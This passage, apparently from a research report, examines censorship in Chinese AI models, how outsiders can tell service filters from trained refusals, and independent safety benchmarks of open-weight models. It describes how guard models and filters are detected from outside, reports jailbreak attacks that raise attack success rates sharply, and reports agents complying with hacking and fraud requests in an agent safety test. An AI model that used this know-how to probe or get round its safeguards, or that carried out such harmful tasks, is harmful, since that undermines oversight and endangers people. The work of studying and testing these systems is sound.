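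As the researchers added more examples, the model more often restricted sensitive Chinese subjects other than Taiwan. It also more often answered ordinary science questions without any written reasoning. A developer who tried to restrict one subject this way could therefore restrict others unintentionally.

This experiment is good evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning can produce behaviour like R1's, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek used this method. The share of restricted examples may also matter more than their number. The thirty restricted examples made up about 3% of the training set, and the same share of the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for its distilled models would be more than 23,000.

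### Why derived models lose the restrictions

DeepSeek's distilled models restricted at most 0.3% of the questions that R1 always restricted. R1 and the distilled models learned from the same examples, but only R1 went through a final stage of reinforcement learning, which added a safety reward. If the examples had contained many political scripts, the distilled models should have learned them too. R1 may have acquired most of its restrictions in the final stage, which would explain the difference. Political test results from before and after that stage would settle the question, but DeepSeek hasn't published them.

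The low figures also depend on the researchers' method, which was to ask questions in English and count scripts and refusals. Frank tested the 7-billion-parameter distilled model in Chinese and had people read 32 of its answers. The readers judged none of them accurate and found official framing in 78%. Part of the difference may come from Frank's more hostile questions, and part from the model's origin, because DeepSeek built it on one of Alibaba's models. In Frank's test, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B used official framing in 94% of its answers.

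Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, considered testing the distilled model that DeepSeek built on Llama 70B, an American model from Meta. They dropped it because it stated falsehoods much less often than R1. They suggest that the lower rate may be due to the original Llama model being uncensored.

*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, July 2026) reported a more controlled test by CTGT, a San Francisco company. CTGT used answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash to train new models for financial work. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, gave further details online as cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. CTGT built the new models from OpenAI's gpt-oss models and compared them with both DeepSeek V4 Flash and the unmodified gpt-oss models.

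The test used 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. This separates caution about Chinese politics from caution about atrocities in general. Four language models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human scores. On the main political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the Chinese and comparison prompts differed by 45.45 points. Each student model's difference was within 1 point of its starting model's.

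The teacher's 45-point gap is strong evidence of political restrictions in V4 Flash's weights. OpenRouter blocked some of the prompts, so CTGT ran the weights itself, without any outside company's filter. *R1dacted* offers weaker evidence of restrictions in R1's weights because the host is unknown.

The students' result is much less surprising. Their training data concerned finance and contained nothing politically sensitive about China, as several people pointed out in reply to Gorlla's post. CTGT was testing whether restrictions could pass to a student through unrelated data, which is called subliminal learning. Researchers had already shown, in a paper published by Anthropic, that this happens only when the teacher and student share the same base model, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and gpt-oss don't. CTGT's test gives some reassurance to a bank that distils a Chinese model's financial reasoning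 into an American model. It gives none to someone who trains on a Chinese model's answers about history, and the experiment with 30 Taiwan examples is a reason for them to worry.

Albergotti's headline is also broader than the experiment. CTGT trained American models that didn't have these restrictions, and they didn't acquire them. It didn't undo restrictions in a Chinese model. Gorlla said the company planned to try a student from a Chinese family of models next.

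### R1's reasoning compared with its answers

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for restrictions by comparing R1's reasoning with its answers to the user. In February and March 2025 they asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 social issues from China Digital Times's archive. They used DeepSeek's API, so the results reflect both the model and any filter on that service.

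Twelve prompts produced neither reasoning nor an answer. For four of them, the API returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter. The other eight replies were blank, and a filter is only one possible cause.

For the rest, Qiu and colleagues calculated a relevance score:

relevance = (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning) × 100

If three words from the topic appear in the reasoning and one appears in the answer, the score is 33. In 72 cases, about 11% of the total, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its words. This never happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China. The omissions were most common for legal institutions, politics and historical events, and there were none for technology or the environment.

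The score is crude because an answer can score 0 if it discusses the topic in other words, or 100 if it repeats the topic's name and then recites the official position. An output filter that replaced R1's answer with stock text would also produce a score of 0, so these 72 cases can't be confidently attributed to training.

To find out what R1 had left out, Qiu and colleagues gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's answers contained fewer references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation than V3's did. The same weights produce both R1's reasoning and its answer, but the researchers assumed that R1 passes its reasoning to a base model, which then writes the answer. A difference between R1's answer and V3's may therefore reflect the two models' different training rather than anything that happened between R1's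 reasoning and its answer.

The audit is hard to reconcile with *R1dacted*. *R1dacted* found that R1 restricted almost all its questions in Chinese and gave no reasoning when it did so. In the audit, R1 reasoned about the topic in every case except the 12 that failed completely. Differences in the prompts may explain this. The audit covered many milder subjects, including public health, the economy and culture, and it asked for comments rather than putting direct questions. *R1dacted* also found that R1 didn't restrict summaries or translations. The endpoints may have differed as well. Sending the same questions to DeepSeek's API and to a downloaded copy would help to separate these explanations.

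### Political refusals across nine models

Pan and Xu compared four models from Chinese developers with five from American ones. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had suppressed on social media. For most models, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Pan and Xu also counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, such as Gao Yu being a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek had the highest rate of completely inaccurate answers, at about 22%, while the non-Chinese models ranged from 6% to 10%.

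A program counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I do not know". Its results matched human and AI judgements more than 90% of the time, but it can count honest ignorance as a refusal, and it misses long scripted replies. This method, or a filter on the service, may help explain why DeepSeek refused about a third of these questions while only 2.7% of R1's restricted answers in *R1dacted* were refusals.

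Pan and Xu tested the models through APIs and didn't set out to separate trained refusals from filtered ones. Their manual tests of the products also found conversations that the service shut down or deleted, which the refusal rates don't include. The study is good evidence that Chinese products restrict political subjects more than American ones, but it can't show how much of that restriction would remain in a downloaded copy.

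### Pretraining data or deliberate training

Even if a restriction is in the weights, the model's developer may not have put it there on purpose. China's government controls much of what people publish in Chinese, so any company that trains on Chinese web pages trains partly on text shaped by that control.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a large public training set with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. More than 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in the set, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the material in place.

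To test its effect, they continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an American model trained on little Chinese text, and then gave it ordinary assistant training in English. After further pretraining on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news and random Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. The experiment didn't train the model to avoid any subject, so pretraining data alone can produce a slant.

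Pan and Xu think deliberate compliance with the law is probably also an important factor. They argue that if Chinese models were simply weaker, or made for different customers, they should also refuse more of the 30 less sensitive questions in the set. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on those questions. This is a reasonable argument against a general lack of ability as the explanation, but a weaker one against pretraining data. Censors remove the most sensitive subjects from the Chinese web, so a model trained on it would know least about the subjects a company would want to restrict.

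Casademunt and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models often made false statements about subjects such as Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, but occasionally answered the same questions correctly. A model can't reliably give specific correct facts it never learned, so something other than missing knowledge must explain many of the false answers.

Comparing models with the same pretraining is a more direct test. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 from one pretrained model, yet V3 restricted only 13.4% of the questions that R1 restricted. Choosing questions that R1 restricted exaggerates the difference, but R1 also restricted about 95% of the fresh questions, and V3 would probably not restrict a larger share of those. The difference must have arisen in post-training unless the two endpoints caused it. Frank found a similar contrast between two 9-billion-parameter models from Z.ai. In Chinese,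 GLM-4 had an average slant of 1.08, while GLM-Z1, which has the same architecture but had further reinforcement learning, averaged 3.75.

| Observation | Slanted pretraining data | Deliberate post-training | Filter on the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| American models are more favourable to China's government in Chinese | Expected | Not expected | Not expected |
| Models with the same pretraining differ sharply | Not expected | Expected | Possible if the endpoints differ |
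| A downloaded copy skips its reasoning and recites a script | Unlikely | Expected | Impossible |
| A model states facts in English that it avoids in Chinese | Possible | Expected if the training was mainly in Chinese | Possible if the filter targets Chinese words |

Pretraining data probably explains part of the milder slant, including the slant in American models. Refusals and R1's scripts, which replace the reasoning that R1 writes for almost everything else, are much more likely to come from post-training than from pretraining data. It is harder to establish whether DeepSeek intended each restriction, because the effect of rewarding "safe" answers could spread to subjects that nobody listed, just as the effect of the Taiwan examples did. But the law, the choice of subjects and the official wording make it unlikely that the pattern as a whole is accidental.

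### What comparisons across languages can show

Asking the same question in two languages is a simple test that doesn't require access to the weights. GLM-Z1 gave Frank detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of his English questions about sensitive Chinese subjects, but refused questions in Chinese about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The refusals therefore can't be due to ignorance of the facts. Testers can't tell which part of the system is responsible unless they also control the endpoint, because a filter that blocks only Chinese terms would produce the same result.

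Small models may also just be worse in Chinese. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini evaded 59% of the Chinese-language questions in Frank's test, although Microsoft has no obvious reason to make it follow Chinese policy. Small samples can also mislead. In a first screen with 8 pairs of questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to restrict Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more than matching Western ones, but the difference fell to 9 points with 32 pairs.

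Pan and Xu found higher refusal rates in Chinese than in English for all models, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American developers' models. They conclude that the language of the training data can't explain everything. However, a model may carry over into English what it learned from Chinese text, which would narrow the gap between languages without any deliberate restriction.

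American models offer a more informative comparison because their developers aren't subject to the Chinese rules. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus were more favourable to Beijing when researchers questioned them in Chinese rather than English. Training data is the likelier cause. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) keeps the language constant and varies only the script. Identical prompts drew more opinionated answers in Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, than in the Simplified characters used in mainland China.

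A fuller design varies both the language and the developer's country, as Lim and Röttger (2026) did with 36,000 prompts on 60 American and Chinese political issues. Even then, a developer's country affects several things at once, which *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* lists as the training data, the languages a model supports and the moderation rules for its answers. To separate trained restrictions from filtered ones, a tester would also have to put every question, in each language, to both the downloaded model on its own and the maker's service.

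## Signs by which an outsider can tell a filter from a trained refusal

Someone who can reach a model only through a company's service can't switch off the filter and compare, so they have to work out the cause of a refusal from what the service sends back. An error code or a withdrawn answer is good evidence that a filter acted. A stock sentence, a refusal that never varies, or an odd delay is much weaker evidence, because trained models and ordinary server software produce these too.

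### Filters in five Chinese chat services

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at the network security conference NDSS, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) looked for filters in Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 questions meant to trigger censorship, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. From 9 to 16 March 2025, a program typed all 240 versions into every service five times, starting a new chat each time and leaving web search on. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their browser and each service to compare the text the server sent with the text on the screen.

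A service could block an exchange at four points: when the question arrived (an input block), after planning a search, after the search results came in, or while the model was writing its answer (an output block). All five services blocked both inputs and outputs. Only Baidu-Chat blocked between planning a search and returning results, and only Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi blocked after a search. The table counts a question as blocked if a filter stopped it in at least one of the five runs.

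| Service | English, of 80 | Simplified Chinese, of 80 | Traditional Chinese, of 80 | Total, of 240 | Most common block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | Output (79% of its blocks) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | Input (89%) |

These counts measure filtering, not how restricted each service is overall. Doubao's filter let 226 questions through, but its model may have refused some of them or answered with the official position. The researchers also chose questions that were likely to be blocked, so Baidu-Chat's count of 186 is a poor guide to ordinary use.

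### An explicit error code

The DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen services all returned messages that identify a content filter. This is the strongest sign available to an outsider, because a language model produces only text, and the service's software fills in the error fields around it.

A tester can miss a filter's error message. DeepSeek shows the user no warning or pop-up after blocking an input, so a tester can tell the block from a trained refusal only by inspecting the network traffic. DeepSeek and Kimi also returned their errors with HTTP status code 200, which means success, while Qwen returned its input blocks with 400, which means a bad request. The services also use different labels, such as "content-filter" on one and "data-inspection-failed" on another.

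A label mismatch like this can ruin a test. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) had models play a guessing game, using a program that identified cut-off answers by the label "max_tokens". Google's Gemini uses the same label in capitals, so the program missed its cut-off answers and treated fragments of abandoned reasoning as moves. Gemini appeared to have lost all eight of its hardest games, but it won six when they were rerun after a fix.

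A filter may return an error that doesn't mention filtering. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) used five models to label 6,675 prompts as requests for either code or information. Requests to one of them, gpt-oss-120b, went through the marketplace OpenRouter to the host OpenInference, and 131 failed. Eight succeeded on a retry, but the other 123 failed every time with status 403 ("forbidden"), while harmless requests to the same model from the same account went through. Of those 123 prompts, 115 came from a single collection of plainly harmful requests. A filter at the host or the marketplace is therefore by far the most likely cause. It apparently blocked the prompts even though the model only had to label them, not carry them out.

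Other errors have nothing to do with content. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark whose questions are hidden in stories, separates filter blocks from transport errors, which are failures to exchange data with the service. Kimi K3 failed to answer 157 of 600 times, all because of transport errors. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 586 times, 585 of them because of filter blocks. A tester who counted every failure as a refusal would wrongly conclude that Kimi K3 refused 26% of the questions.

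Even when an error clearly comes from a filter, an outsider can seldom tell what triggered it. *Playing log(N)-Questions* used prompts containing up to 1,024 Wikipedia paragraphs, and the services of Z.ai and Moonshot rejected some of the largest ones. The researchers traced the rejections to three paragraphs, which covered a class of Taiwanese frigates, a purged Chinese intellectual and a Hong Kong activist. The sentence that triggered Z.ai's filter mentioned both the activist's detention and an allegation involving prostitutes, so either political or sexual content could have been the cause.

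In these tests, Moonshot returned a "high risk" error, which its documentation explains in two different ways. The rejected requests cost nothing, which suggests that they never reached the model.

Among the models that *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* covers, only DeepSeek and Gemini returned such errors when asked about political figures. Gemini refused more often with its default filters on than with its adjustable filters off. But the researchers list a different version of Gemini for each setting, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

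### An answer that appears and is withdrawn

If words vanish from the screen, other software removed them, because a model only adds text to the end of its answer and can't take back what it has already sent. Unlike the other signs, this one also shows how the model responded before the filter acted. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen's service who leads China, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, and the page then replaced it with a content warning. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the text that arrived before an output block was on average nearly as long as a complete answer. Kimi's filter usually blocked the answer earlier.

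When a service withdraws an answer, that is good evidence that the trained model would not have refused in that setting. The answer may still not have been frank, since the filter may have removed an answer that merely repeated the official position. The service's search results and system prompt may also have shaped the answer, so a downloaded copy of the model could respond differently.

The withdrawal is easy to miss because the text may be visible for only a moment. A program that saves the final page records what looks like an ordinary refusal. Baidu-Chat's version looks more like a technical fault because the server sends the full answer but the page displays only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. The researchers ruled out a slow browser because answers to the same questions were cut short in repeated runs.

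An output filter may be responsible for a refusal even if no text appears before the refusal. Some services hold back an answer until the filter has checked it, so users never see the rejected text.

### A fixed sentence delivered all at once

Chat services usually send a model's answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Kimi, for example, sent "The", " Op" and "ium" separately in an answer about the Opium Wars. A whole sentence that arrives in one piece suggests that other software inserted it. Baidu-Chat sent refusals this way after some searches.

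Doubao is the hardest case in the study. It sends no error code, and its stock sentence, "Sorry, I can't answer your question", looks like a normal reply. Sometimes a line before it states that the model has finished thinking. The researchers classified the reply as a block only when it came with a pop-up suggesting a change of subject, so anyone who saved only the text would reasonably record a trained refusal.

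Testers without access to the traffic often take repeated wording as a sign of a filter. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* classes a refusal as "canned" if its exact text appears at least a set number of times. By this rule, the Russian services GigaChat and YandexGPT used canned refusals, as did Baidu's Wenxiaoyan on rare occasions. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of threshold can make the classification ambiguous.

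Trained models also give repetitive refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. GPT-4o gave 144 refusals without a reason, and 72% of them were identical. Two Llama 3.1 models also relied on short templates. All the requests went through OpenRouter, so a hidden filter could in principle have written some of these replies. But the Llama templates varied slightly, for instance using "accommodate" instead of "fulfill", which is more typical of a model than of a stored message. Ablove and colleagues found only five different texts among 57 refusals that they attribute to training.

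The reasons given in a refusal don't help much either. In one example from Li and colleagues, Vicuna-13B, an open model, refused a request with the explanation that it "goes against my programming". A reader could easily take that for a filter's message.

Someone who runs the filter can tell its blocks from the model's own refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, knew the exact sentence their guard models returned, so they could count blocks by searching for it. In one test, 91 of 100 responses were refusals, and none came from the guard model. They warn that searching for similar wording would count some of the model's own refusals as blocks.

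A refusal that arrives all at once is better evidence of a filter than wording repeated across refusals, but only if the service normally streams its answers. If a caller asks an API for the complete answer, the text arrives all at once whether the model or a filter wrote it.

### The same outcome on every repeat

Input blocks in the NDSS study were almost perfectly consistent. Qwen's service, for example, blocked 33 questions at the input, each in all five runs. Output blocks varied much more. Of the 349 questions that an output filter blocked at least once, only 29 were blocked in all five runs. An input filter receives the same text each time, whereas an output filter receives a new answer. The questions that output filters blocked every time tend to be ones whose answers always contain the sensitive material. DeepSeek's service consistently blocked answers about who leads China because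 they named Xi Jinping.

Questions that drew a trained refusal did so in about three runs out of five on average. It is tempting to conclude that a refusal on every run must come from an input filter. But how often a trained refusal repeats depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. For a choice between two tokens:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

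Suppose one token decides whether the model refuses, and at temperature 1 the model is nine times as likely to start a refusal as an answer.

| Temperature | Odds of refusing | Chance of refusing once | Chance of refusing five times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% | 99.99% |

At low temperatures, a trained refusal looks as fixed as a filter, and users of a chat app usually don't know its temperature.

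Many trained refusals are stable even at temperature 1. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested each harmful prompt with five random seeds, which are the starting points for the model's random choices, and most prompts drew consistent refusals. At temperature 1, between 12% and 24% of the prompts produced both refusals and answers, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token, 5% to 12% still did, partly because of small variations in computation and errors in judging the responses.

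Repeated refusals are weak evidence of a filter, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an input filter always blocks a certain question, and 80% of trained refusals also repeat five times out of five. Five refusals in five attempts then multiply the odds of a filter by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability of a filter rises from 50% to about 56%.

A host's software can make the model's own refusals even more consistent. The method in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) returns the same model-written refusal on every run for the prompts it selects, even at a high temperature. A host may also store an answer and reuse it for similar questions.

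Mixed results from repeating a prompt are more informative than consistent ones because they count against an input filter, but they don't rule one out. *Playing log(N)-Questions* reports that Moonshot's filter let a prompt through twice, then blocked it ten times in a row. The researchers therefore trusted a single block but treated a prompt as acceptable only after three passes in a row.

### Unusual delay

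Timing is weak evidence of a filter. A very fast refusal might mean that an input filter rejected the request before the model started, and a pause might mean that an output filter was checking the text. But a trained refusal is also fast if it is short, and DeepSeek's R1 skips its usual reasoning when it gives a scripted political answer. Ablove and colleagues classified blocks by the messages in the traffic rather than by timing.

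Response times vary for many other reasons. Servers often keep the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, which shortens the wait. Because the shorter wait can reveal what other people have asked, *Mirage* (2026) proposes delaying some of these fast responses so they look like slow ones. An outsider could mistake that delay for a safety check. Many hosts also use speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. As *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) explains, the number of accepted tokens depends on the input, so two harmless requests can take different amounts of time.

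Response times vary even more among models that reason before answering. In *Playing log(N)-Questions*, the same set of games took xAI's Grok 25 hours and Gemini 3.6 hours, mainly because Grok wrote more reasoning. A provider outage lengthened the run for Claude Opus 5. A delay that appears only on sensitive questions is a reason to look for other signs of a filter, but it isn't enough to identify one.

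### Identifying the guard model

In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the guard model in a system by comparing the system's refusals with the decisions of four openly available guard models: WildGuard and three versions of Llama Guard. They built 11 test systems around Llama 3.1 and another 11 around GPT-4o. In each group, one system had no added guard model and the other ten each had a different one. When the guard model checked inputs, the method correctly determined which of the four candidates, if any, each system used.

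This laboratory result is impressive, but it covers only a few known systems. The tester needs a copy of the candidate guard model, so they can't use the method to identify a private filter that a company built from scratch. The score also counts refusals regardless of cause. When the researchers removed one part of the method, it falsely detected Llama Guard 3 in a system that had only WildGuard.

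Even correctly identifying a service's filter doesn't show whether the filter or the model produced a particular refusal. A service may run WildGuard on every request while its model declines some of those that WildGuard lets through. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Hackett and Garraghan try to tell the two apart for individual refusals from outside a deployed system.

### Whether a host serves the published weights

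If a company claims to host an open-weight model, an outsider can test the claim by comparing the hosted model's answers with those of a downloaded copy. Models choose tokens partly at random, so even two copies of the same model will rarely produce identical text. The tester therefore has to compare the whole range of answers each gives.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of samples could plausibly come from the same source. They collected about ten answers to each prompt from the endpoint and from a reference copy of the weights. The similarity of two answers was the number of positions at which they had the same character. The test then combines three averages:

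difference = similarity within reference answers + similarity within endpoint answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

Suppose two reference answers match at 60 positions on average, two endpoint answers at 70, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 50. The difference is 60 + 70 − 2 × 50 = 30. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the difference would be near zero. To judge whether 30 is unusually large, the tester calculates the same figure many times for pairs of samples that both come from the reference copy. In the audit of real services, an endpoint failed a comparison if fewer than 1% of these figures were at least as large as its own.

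In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a real change about three times in four. The changes included watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024, each offering one of four Llama models. To allow for a common and accepted reduction in precision, they failed an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the half-precision weights. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

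However, a mismatch doesn't show that there is a filter. The test prompts were Wikipedia passages, programming tasks and ordinary chat requests, which a safety filter would rarely block. Quantization, watermarking, further training or a mistake in the sampling settings could also cause a mismatch. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) adds that a host's system prompt can change the answers enough to make an unchanged model look like a different one.

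Passing the tests does not rule out a filter either. Microsoft's Azure passed all its tests, but a filter that did not act on these harmless prompts would not have changed the result.

Later tests are better at detecting model substitution, though none is designed to find a filter. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that is more sensitive when a host sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from one-token answers, using biases such as favoring certain numbers when asked for a random one. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for the legitimate choices that honest hosts make, and requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest endpoint in its evaluation. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), small temperature changes are almost undetectable in the text, while the effect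 of reduced precision depends on the model.

Using harmful prompts would make the comparison more relevant to refusals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to companies that resell access to models, using two sets of harmful prompts as well as mathematics and science questions. But the reference answers came from the official services, which may also have filters, so a difference on the harmful prompts could come from a filter on either service or from the reseller serving a different model.

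For an open-weight model, a tester could avoid this problem by using a downloaded copy as the reference and running the test twice, once with ordinary prompts and once with prompts likely to cause refusals. If the answers matched only on the ordinary prompts, a filter would become a much more likely explanation, because further training usually affects more than its intended subject. For example, when Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on code, their test detected the change on Wikipedia prompts more than half the time after a single pass through the data. Alibaba's QwQ-32B would be a good model to test this way because it was stricter on the official website than as a local copy. The two tests still couldn't rule out a system prompt that forbids only a few subjects, since it might leave ordinary answers almost unchanged.

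## What independent safety tests of open-weight models measure

A tester who downloads a model's weights doesn't need error codes to tell whether a filter acted, because a copy run on its own has no filter. Outsiders normally can't test a closed model without its filters. To rank open and closed models together, testers must either compare open models run on their own with complete closed services or persuade the closed developers to switch off their filters. Testers have tried both, and some have avoided the problem by testing only open-weight models.

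### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index covering 56 models. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists its five evaluations. Four are based on public tests: FORTRESS (Scale AI's benchmark for risks to national security and public safety), CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, which checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

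The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The bank email might not qualify, since companies send similar fake emails to train their staff. Artificial Analysis also left out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement, including ideological preference, so the index doesn't measure the political restrictions found in R1.

Each model's score combines its refusal rate on harmful requests with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the refusal rate. If the score were an average that counted the refusal rate twice, a model that refused 95% of the harmful requests and answered 80% of the harmless ones would score (2 × 95 + 80) ÷ 3 = 90. With the two rates swapped, it would score 85. A model that refused everything would still score about 67, so the two rates are worth reading separately.

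Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their makers' endpoints, with whatever filters the makers apply, and ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. Its stated aim was to simulate how "a motivated actor" could use each model.

With this set-up, every refusal by an open-weight model comes from the model itself. A closed model's refusals can come from the model or the service, and Artificial Analysis reports API refusals and model refusals separately. Even these separate figures don't show how well a closed model was trained, because the test can't record how the model would have answered the requests the API blocked. If the API blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 35 of the other 40, the refusal rate is 95%, but the model alone might refuse between 35 and 95 of them. An open-weight model that refused 90 of the same requests would rank lower, although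 its training might be far better.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that the benchmarks overlap heavily. Three factors explained most of the variation between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are and how they handle harm that depends on context. Several refusal tests may therefore measure much the same tendency, so averaging their results doesn't combine independent pieces of evidence. On some of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score.

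### Thirty-two models on the testers' own servers

Researchers who study only open-weight models can test them all under the same conditions. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Huawei did this with 32 models from 13 families, ranging from 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They ran each model on their own servers with its recommended settings. They used about 22,000 prompts from five public collections, including HarmBench and XSTest, and made 4.6 million API calls. The prompts covered 56 jailbreak techniques, and the team added four attacks of their own.

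Alibaba's guard model, Qwen3Guard, labeled each response by majority vote over nine classifications. A response counted as safe only if both the written reasoning and the final answer were safe.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b ranked safest, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. The gpt-oss models ranked this high even though the test penalized harmful reasoning and OpenAI had put no direct training pressure on their reasoning. The least safe families were ByteDance's Seed-OSS, the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and an older generation of Mistral's models. Size affected safety less than training and the ability to reason before answering.

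The ranking depends heavily on how Li and colleagues combined the results. For each prompt collection, they took the highest success rate that any of their attacks achieved against a model, then averaged these maximums over the five collections. One kind of attack, which only some interfaces permit, raised the attack success rate for Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct from 0.6% to 96.5%. A ranking based on the lower figure would have put that model among the safest.

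Using the maximum is reasonable for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve, since attackers can keep whichever method works. But it puts models with optional reasoning at a disadvantage. The researchers tested these models with reasoning on and with it off, so they faced twice as many attack settings, and adding settings can raise the maximum but not lower it.

Nine votes reduce the judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. If Qwen3Guard misses the same kinds of harmful output that Alibaba's chat models tend to produce, the Qwen models will look safer than they are. There is less reason to suspect the researchers of favouring their employer, Huawei, because they ranked its openPangu-Embedded-7B-v1.1 below Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is more than a year older. The ranking also doesn't account for over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests.

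Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring trained safety alone. It also provides evidence that post-training can weaken that safety, because the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, apparently without a safety reward, consistently did worse than the models they started from. The distillation may have weakened refusals that the original developers had trained into those models.

### When the model can act

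A model that works as an agent can do harm by using tools as well as by writing text. In December 2026, Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' blind votes, published a safety test of 15 open-weight models working as agents. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests involving hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Every model attempted each request five times in a sandbox cut off from the internet and from real accounts, and other models judged whether it had actually helped.

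The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%. Kimi K3.1 Pro was next at 8.4%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest at 44.2%. The models complied more often with requests for fraud (18.9%), which include the bank email, than with requests for hacking (11.6%).

In 29.5% of cases, the agent refused only after it had used a tool. A judge who read only the last message would miss this, although the action may have been harmless, such as opening a file. The report treats a model's first move as important because 26.9% of runs that began with a tool ended in compliance, compared with 2.1% of runs that began with text. But a model that is going to refuse will usually say so in its first reply, so making models write before they act might reduce compliance by much less than that difference.

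Arena's sandbox controlled what the agent could reach, but it would rule out a host's filter only if the model itself ran inside the sandbox. 凤凰网科技 also notes that no one was there to press the model further, and that Arena plans to test closed models the same way.

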